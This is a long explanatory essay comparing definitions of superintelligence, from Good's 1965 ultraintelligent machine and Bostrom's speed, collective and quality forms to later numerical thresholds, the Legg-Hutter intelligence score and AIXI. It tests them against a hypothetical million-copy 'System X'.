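# How to define superintelligence, and what the definition implies for strategy

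## Where the word comes from and what a definition has to do

Superintelligence, or ASI when the system is artificial, means an intellect far more capable than humans across a broad range of tasks. Almost everyone who uses the word would accept this definition, but they disagree about which humans, which tasks, how large a gap, and how much time and equipment the machine and the humans each get. A machine might outdo every living mathematician at mathematics and still negotiate worse than a competent estate agent. Whether that machine is superintelligent depends on the definition, and so do the conclusions people draw about who would hold power and how fast the world would change.

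### Intelligence, capability and AGI

Most of this literature defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A chess program has a little of it because it can win games, while a person has far more because they can also learn to cook, argue a case in court and find their way home from a strange town. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formal score, which is roughly an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, takes from this score the view that intelligence lies on a continuum, so nobody needs to fix the exact point at which "super" begins. Intelligence in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or whether the goals are good.

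Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel takes credit for spreading the term but not for inventing it. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at median human ability. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are.

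A system's capability is what it can do when given a task and stated resources, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A model that can find security holes in a bank's software has that capability even if its developer blocks every request to do so. Capability can also be jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the extreme case because it plays Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else. Jaggedness makes "smarter than humans" ambiguous, because when a system is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, there is no obvious ranking until somebody decides how much each task counts.

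### An old word and a newer idea

*Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024) traces the word through the Oxford English Dictionary to 1822, when it referred to God. From 1839 it could also mean spiritual insight beyond the human range, and from about 1876 simply great intellectual power. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* entry gives the same first date. Its present definition, an entity that surpasses humans in overall intelligence "or in some particular measure of intelligence", is wide enough that it would include AlphaGo, which outplays humans at Go.

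Some news explainers credit the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* dates his use of it to the early 1950s but cites no document, and the word was in print some eighty years before he was born. There is better evidence that he discussed related ideas. In a 1948 lecture he considered whether an automaton must always build something simpler than itself. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute quoted in Miessler's *What the Singularity Actually Means*, recalled a conversation about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. That is a claim about history and does not define an intellect.

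Later writers go back to the definition by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

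Good wrote the definition to start that argument. Because it covers "all" intellectual activities, it includes machine design, so Good doesn't have to show separately that the machine would be good at it. But the argument needs only that one ability. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was hopeless at poetry would set off the same chain. And no definition can establish that an explosion would follow. That depends on whether each generation of machines improves on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going, which is an empirical question about research.

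Good wanted the machine built, and his opening sentence says that human survival depends on building it early. Because it would be expensive, he also asked what it would be worth. An earlier paper, Good (1962), suggests what he had in mind. Once a machine reached the level of a "baby Newton", people could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Medicine would then make giant strides every month. The machines could also give political and economic advice, which would be needed because they would cause unemployment and overpopulation. In the 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that looks considerably more accurate given today's neural networks.

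### Bostrom's definition of 1998

The usual modern definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

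Bostrom used his definition for a different purpose, to argue that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His argument relied largely on counting operations. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. That is roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, based on the computing power needed to imitate the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of Moravec's figure. If computing speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

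A definition that uses human brains as its yardstick and allows any material suits this argument well, since the argument compares the computing power of a brain with that of a machine. The hardware forecast held up at first, and Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure. But the faster hardware did not bring general AI. The software half of the case was always weaker, because it rested on what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would reveal the brain's basic principles within fifteen years. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to set out the case for early arrival, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

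Bostrom relied on more than Good's feedback loop to explain how AI would go beyond human level. Faster hardware alone would make an AI think twice as fast, then four times as fast, until it became what some called "weak superintelligence", which has the abilities of a human brain at much greater speed. AIs would also copy skills from one another without repeating the training. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), posted online that August, contrasts weak superintelligence with strong superintelligence, which is better in kind as well as faster. No amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and perhaps no amount would make a human brain equivalent to a strong superintelligence. He conceded that the distinction "may not be clear-cut".

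He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but he wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion is hard to apply, because a network of computers may qualify while a network of scientists may not, depending on whether the parts make up one intellect. Identical programs that share what they learn are especially difficult to classify, since they are closer to a single mind than a university is but can still work on a million separate things. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the word common, reworded the definition.

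### Why the wording matters now

By December 2026, AI systems had produced results that make the question practical. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support the computer checking of proofs, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose a mathematical setting that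 seemed likely to let him combine two ideas, and he says that Claude supplied a decisive step near the end. In software, Genewein and colleagues list an AI port of a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. In remarks reported in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, concluded that the remaining obstacles to AI outperforming the best humans everywhere are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence.

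That is the opinion of a man who runs an AI laboratory. In September, before the proof, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that AI systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The two could agree about every test result and still disagree, because Wang is thinking of the hardest intellectual problems and Mitchell of the whole range of things people do. Meanwhile, campaigners want to halt the development of superintelligence, two members of Congress plan a bill to ban it, and the US government adopted the term "super intelligence" before defining it.

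### Five questions for any definition

An argument that begins "once there is superintelligence" can only use what the definition has put into the word. Five questions bring that out.

1. Compared with whom? Good and Bostrom both chose the cleverest individuals. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, offered CBS News a far more demanding example, a cluster of AIs smarter than "all 8 billion of us" together. The distance between these is enormous. No single engineer, however gifted, could design and build an airliner, and companies do it routinely.

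2. On which tasks? "Practically every field" allows exceptions without naming them. If the exception is writing sonnets, little changes. If it is getting people to cooperate, the system may depend on human go-betweens for most of what it wants done.

3. By what margin? "Far surpass" and "much smarter" have no units, and the same edge is worth different amounts in different places. A modest advantage in skill wins most games of chess. A doctor slightly better than the best living diagnostician would save few extra patients.

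4. With what time and tools? A copy of a human brain running a thousand times faster wins any contest with a deadline and may only tie in one without. Tools matter as much. Genewein and colleagues observe that humans with unlimited time and technology could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the task, in which case nothing would ever surpass them. They therefore hold the human side to the technology of 2010. Neither Good nor Bostrom set any such terms.

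5. What follows for the world if a system meets the definition? Good inferred an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded: a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and nobody can be certain that it would cure ageing. An author can also write the consequence into the definition, but then the consequence no longer counts as a discovery about superintelligence.

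### System X

Definitions of superintelligence are easier to compare when they are applied to the same example. Suppose System X runs as a million copies, each working at ten times human speed. Each copy matches a leading human expert in software and mathematics, but only an average person in negotiation and long-term planning. System X has no robots, so it has to get someone else to move, build or test things in the physical world.

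All the ingredients are familiar. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying and faster processing among the advantages of digital systems over brains, and expect both to grow with computing power. The jaggedness also matches the pattern of the 2026 results, with greater strength in code and proofs.

In one calendar year the million copies do ten million years of expert work, provided that the work can be divided among them. If each step depends on the one before, the gain is only tenfold, so a line of thought that would occupy one mathematician for thirty years still takes a copy three. Working faster saves almost no time when a step depends on a laboratory, a court or a counterparty who wants time to decide. It is also unclear how capable a million average negotiators would be together. They could prepare at length for every meeting and compare notes afterwards, which might make them formidable,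 or they might all make the same mistake.

The test for each definition is whether System X counts as superintelligent under it, and which of the five answers determines the result. A single copy of System X beats the best human only in speed, but together the copies amount to more first-rate programmers than any company has ever employed.

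## Superintelligence as outperforming humans in nearly every field

Many later writers quote or adapt the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes it as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this definition tentative. He deliberately left open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious, because he wanted to know what would lead to superintelligence and what its effects would be. Two systems with the same abilities would win the same contracts and design the same weapons, even if one were a simulated brain, the other were a neural network, and neither felt anything. He accepted that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions. For example, whether it would be wrong to switch the system off may depend on whether the system is conscious.

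The definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence is created, which limits its use for strategy. A person with radically enhanced genes might conceivably meet the definition, but they would take twenty years to grow up and nobody could copy them. Software with the same abilities could be running in several data centres within a week. Anyone predicting how quickly the rest of the world would have to react needs to know which kind of superintelligence to expect.

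In a second definition, Bostrom said superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) discussed this wording in a Gresham College lecture and said Bostrom conceded that it was vague. This definition compares systems with better human minds, but "many" is weaker than "virtually all", so a system that was hopeless in a handful of fields could meet this definition and fail the other. Wilks's main complaint was that Bostrom called AI dangerous without examining in detail how it works. That seems a fair objection to a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but a weaker one to a claim about what a system could do once it had certain abilities, since such a claim can be true however the system works.

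### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on his book, compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do but much faster, according to Pablo's paraphrase of Bostrom in *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original did. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, in a passage reproduced by the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). The arithmetic holds up, since a four-hour afternoon at that speed contains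 about four and a half years of thought. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day contains eight million hours, or about 900 years of continuous thought, which Bostrom rounds to a millennium. If anything, his estimate is low, because a human researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to put in that many hours.

Such speeds are not obviously unrealistic. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimate that electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons. The speedup for a simulated brain would be smaller, because imitating one neuron takes many components working in sequence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate the length of that sequence in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say there is no consensus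 on how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand transistor flips in a row. At a billion flips a second, a thousand flips take a microsecond. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second has ten milliseconds between signals, which is ten thousand times as long. This rough bound ignores the time that chips spend moving data.

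The rest of the world would not speed up. Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would really seem to last about 75 minutes.) If a colleague took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like a week. At a million times human speed, a signal to the far side of the Earth and back, which takes at least 0.13 seconds, would seem to take a day and a half. Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might partly get round such delays by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Neither would speed up a clinical trial. If a drug takes ten years to develop, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for patients to respond, a million-fold speedup cuts the six years to about three minutes but leaves the four years unchanged. The mind might use its time to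 design better trials and need fewer of them, but how much time that would save depends on medical facts.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The same wiki has an entry for the term, with the condition that its performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". This is a much higher bar than outperforming a typical human mind, because companies and research communities are presumably cognitive systems too. Bostrom excluded them in 1998 on the grounds that they are not intellects, but under the 2014 wording a collective superintelligence would have to outperform them as well.

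Adding members to a collective improves it only when the work can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a large accounting firm can do more audits than a single accountant, though output often grows more slowly than the number of staff. However, groups gain from specialisation, and teaching someone a skill usually takes less effort than having them work it out alone.

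Science may be the most discouraging example. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances using four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep up with most of what other scientists produce. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were straightforward and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking flawless sheets and then destroying the surface underneath them.

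It matters who is right, because sharing memories might let AIs solve the organisational problem but would not bring back the easy discoveries. I would not rely on the count itself, because it was unpublished and because people who compile lists of great advances may pick about the same number from each generation, however much that generation achieved.

The third form, quality superintelligence, is the hardest to define. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which doesn't say what the quality is. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. Such a mind could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

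The words "in practice" matter because a person with enough paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, which might make every difference in quality seem like a difference in speed. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person doing one a second would need some 30 million years to match one second of its work, and would have no idea what the calculation was about.

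### Why one form might lead to the others

Bostrom says that the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do itself. The speed form does well at a long chain of reasoning, and the collective form at a million separate small jobs. But he thinks they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one, and a large enough collective could build faster computers. This is consistent with his earlier point that speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one, because a fast human mind might build a quality superintelligence even if it never became one.

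The claim is only about what each form could eventually do. The fast mind needs chips, electricity and enough talent for AI research, and its owners have to let it do the work. The distinction between forms hardly matters for strategy if getting from one to another takes a month, but if it takes thirty years, governments would face very different problems depending on which form came first.

### Later wordings

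Later definitions keep the idea of near-universal superiority but change the details. Bostrom's definition relies on the word "virtually" to cover tasks where a superintelligence could not greatly outperform humans, such as tic-tac-toe, in which nobody can beat a competent player. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) handles such cases by requiring a superintelligence either to be better than all humans by a significant margin or to play as well as anyone possibly could.

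In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. Most occupations involve both. A doctor, for example, predicts how an illness will develop and steers the patient towards recovery. Their definition avoids listing fields and ties superintelligence closely to the ability to achieve goals.

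AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, defines artificial superintelligence by how far it exceeds the best humans. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the system and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The forecast calls a system that only matches the top experts a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI. The news site DIGIT had summarised the original scenario as forecasting a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses a more demanding comparison, requiring the system to outperform collective human expertise.

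| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2014, main wording | Humans | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom 2014, second wording | The best current minds | Greatly outperforms | Many very general domains |
| Yudkowsky | All humans | Significant, or perfect play | All cognitive domains |
| Yudkowsky and Soares 2025 | Any human | Much better | Almost all prediction and steering |
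| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice the gap from median professional to best | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | Far surpasses | All domains |

A numerical margin is precise only if it comes with a scale. Suppose a superintelligence must beat the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, and that a job takes the median programmer ten hours and the best programmer five. If we measure the gap in hours, the superintelligence must finish ten hours faster than the best programmer, which is impossible. If we use ratios, the best programmer is twice as fast as the median. Applying that doubling twice makes the superintelligence four times as fast as the best programmer, so it finishes in 75 minutes. Ratios are clearly the sensible scale for programming speed, but I don't know which scale is sensible for legal judgement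 or tact.

The AI Futures Project uses this definition as a milestone in a forecast. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AI taking over all of an AI company's coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. The model mainly tracks how well AI systems do AI research. The group says that the step from there to general ability is "very rough", so the forecast is less certain for other fields.

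### What a broad definition is good for

The best reason to define superintelligence as outperforming humans in nearly every field is that nobody then has to guess which ability will matter. I. J. Good singled out machine design. Others worry most about hacking or persuasion, and Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that might let a machine gain the upper hand. Such guesses have a poor record. A general staff in 1935 that tried to list the sciences most likely to decide the next war would have had little reason to include nuclear physics, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. A system that is far better than people at almost everything very probably has the decisive ability, whatever that turns out to be.

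Breadth also affects how much a system depends on people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that profound new issues arise only when machines can "substitute for humans across the board". People have some leverage over a system while it needs them to negotiate for it or judge its plans, but they lose most of that leverage once it does these things better than they can.

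Although meeting a broad definition of superintelligence is strong evidence that a system is powerful, failing to meet it is only weak evidence that the system is safe. A strict reading of "all cognitive domains" would exclude a model that could break into any bank and design new pathogens but wrote terrible novels and couldn't tell when somebody was joking.

Defenders of the broad definition can reply that it was never meant to mark where danger begins. Lopsided systems have other names. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls an extremely jagged AI a "savant". I think this reply successfully defends the broad use of the word, but it also means that a government which waits for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense before taking precautions has misunderstood the definition's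 purpose.

### Which domains, and who weighs them

The phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. One way to settle this is to fix a list of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities, and sets the standard at a well-educated adult. The same domains could be used with a higher standard. However, a list based on human psychology reflects what humans are good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that nobody treats this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

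They also argue that any overall score is arbitrary. To get one, somebody has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. One reasonable scheme might give a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable one would give it a very different score.

This is a serious problem for "human-level" AI but a much smaller one for superintelligence. A system that scores higher than every human in every domain comes out ahead under any positive weights. The problem returns with the exceptions that "virtually all" permits, because somebody has to decide whether the missing domains are trivial. It can also return within a domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, so a more detailed list of tasks would reveal weaknesses that a coarse one hid. They don't think such failures show a lack of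 general intelligence, and they also warn against inferring broad ability from a high IQ test score.

### Fodor's objection

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor makes the deeper criticism that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in three senses and moves between them as the argument requires. The three senses are the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, a single quantity like a very general IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

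The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on both senses. Like Good, Bostrom infers that a machine better than people at everything they do would be skilled at building AI, which uses the first sense. The machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its current level, as in the equation *dI/dt = kI*. This uses the second sense, because the equation requires intelligence to be a single quantity, *I*. Fodor says that no such quantity need exist if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills. But if it is a single quantity, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI.

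Fodor makes a similar point about goals. A machine that can do everything humans do can also reflect on the meaning of life, and he finds it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would keep paperclips as its only goal. He thinks Bostrom can argue for single-minded machines only by switching to the narrow, third sense. He concludes that no single sense makes a fast explosion, a full set of abilities and absurd goals all plausible, though he admits that his ratings are subjective.

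A commenter on Fodor's post called the single quantity "a red herring", since an AI could improve in several respects at once. The mathematics supports this. Let *c* be skill at coding and *e* skill at choosing experiments, and suppose each speeds up the growth of the other, so that *dc/dt = ae* and *de/dt = bc*. Both then grow exponentially, at a rate that approaches √(*ab*), yet neither equation contains a variable for general intelligence. The AI Futures Project's model is similar in that it tracks coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Whether that model produces runaway growth depends largely on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

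So an explosion doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity. But part of Fodor's objection still holds. Only skills that contribute to the loop will grow with it, and negotiation may not be one of them. An explosion in AI research could produce a system that is far better at some skills than others, and we would need experiments to find out whether its other abilities would catch up.

Yudkowsky and Soares's wording also addresses Fodor's doubt that a machine skilled only at planning would be good at manipulating people. Persuading a voter is a steering problem, so a mind that was bad at it would not meet their definition. On goals, the commenter replied that some people combine a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy with appalling aims. This seems right to me, but it shows only that reflection can leave bad goals in place, not how often it would.

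### System X under the three forms

System X is not a speed superintelligence. Each copy can do roughly what a typical person can, and more in software and mathematics, but it runs only ten times faster than a human, so a year's worth of thought takes it five weeks. Bostrom's examples start at a factor of 10,000. If its owners made it a thousand times faster, it would reach that factor, and each copy would qualify even if its negotiating skills were still average. Its negotiating might also improve in practice, since a ten-second pause in a meeting would give it the equivalent of more than a day to think.

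System X comes closest to meeting the definition as a collective. A million first-rate programmers and mathematicians who never sleep would outproduce any existing organisation on work that can easily be split into parts. But the definition requires superior performance across many very general domains, and software and mathematics are only two fields. System X is an average planner, so it fails unless a million copies together can plan excellently. That depends on how similar their mistakes are. If the copies' errors were independent, averaging a million estimates would make the typical error a thousand times smaller. If the correlation between any two copies' errors were 0.5, averaging would reduce it by only 29%, and copies beyond the first few dozen would add almost nothing. Identical copies of one program probably do make similar mistakes, though their owners could give them different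 information and have them criticise one another.

As a quality superintelligence it fails outright, because no copy does anything that a leading human expert could not do.

Its indirect reach is harder to judge. System X is good at software and mathematics, which people use to build AI systems, and it would probably meet the AI Futures Project's milestone for an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is to match the best human researcher's research taste. Choosing a research direction looks a lot like long-term planning, at which System X is only average, so it might need people to pick the experiments before it could build a superintelligence of any form.

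## Superintelligence as a level on a scale of intelligence

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed humans but gives no unit for the gap. If researchers could measure intelligence on a scale, as they measure temperature, they could replace "greatly" with a threshold and define superintelligence as everything above it. The difficulty, as with any overall score, is deciding how to weight the tasks.

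### The Legg-Hutter score

The most general scale is the formal score that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It measures how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The score doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so a person pressing buttons can take the same test as a program.

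Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate. This is why IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. But there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure an environment's complexity, *K*, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is

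Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best one. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. That answer fits the data too, but it would still be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want their score to reward the same preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement is serious because, without the razor, there is no particular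 reason to use these weights.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already devised. AIXI starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and it gives simpler environments a higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments in which that observation was improbable become less likely. It then considers every possible sequence of actions and responses from the world, finds the course of action that would bring the most reward on average, and takes the first action in it. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

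Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment, and even if one could, the search through possible futures would be impractically long. Genewein and colleagues still use AIXI as the top of their continuum of intelligence, an upper limit that real systems can approach. They admit that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains.

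AIXI has the best average performance, but other systems can do better at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would drive better because it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, though it would do worse at anything unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data first. They accept that a specialised program might still beat it on a particular set of tests.

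A bigger problem for defining superintelligence is that nobody knows where people fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the score into a test researchers could run. But until the human score is known, nobody can say which scores would be superhuman.

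### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in this theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. To see why this matters, suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
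| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.55, and B scores 0.45. On the second machine, environment 3 has the shortest program and environment 1 the longest, which swaps their weights. A now scores 0.29 and B scores 0.60, so B ranks as more intelligent than A even though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can change the weights greatly, even though the usual defence is that it hardly affects *K*. Any machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to every program. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the two bits in the example change a weight by a factor of four, and a translator of 100 bits, which is very short, allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

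The choice of machine does limited harm to an agent that only makes predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, and that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, but an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster may never open it and find out.

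Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives great weight to a world where departing from the policy means zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so AIXI never gets evidence against it. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy unless it already expects very little reward.

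The score itself is just as easy to manipulate. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the first action AIXI would choose brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

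Legg and Hutter noticed in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. This may well be true of the machines people would actually choose, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't help, because somebody then has to choose the standard.

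A definition could avoid weights by requiring a superintelligence to be at least as good as humans at everything and better at something. That works for a list of human skills, but Leike and Hutter prove that it fails when every computable environment counts. For any agent, however incompetent, there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes all others, so no other agent can do at least as well in every environment and better in some.

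So a definition of superintelligence has to select the environments that matter, most obviously by asking which ones matter to people. Genewein and colleagues do this when they define ASI by tasks "of human interest and activity". They also say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. The continuum they take from it seems reasonable, but it doesn't measure anything.

### Scales that stop at human level

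Other scales measure AI systems directly against people. The best known is *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system (level 2) on this scale must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system (level 5) outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Superhuman narrow AI already exists. Morris and colleagues' examples, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), include the chess program Stockfish. They call superhuman general AI "artificial superintelligence".

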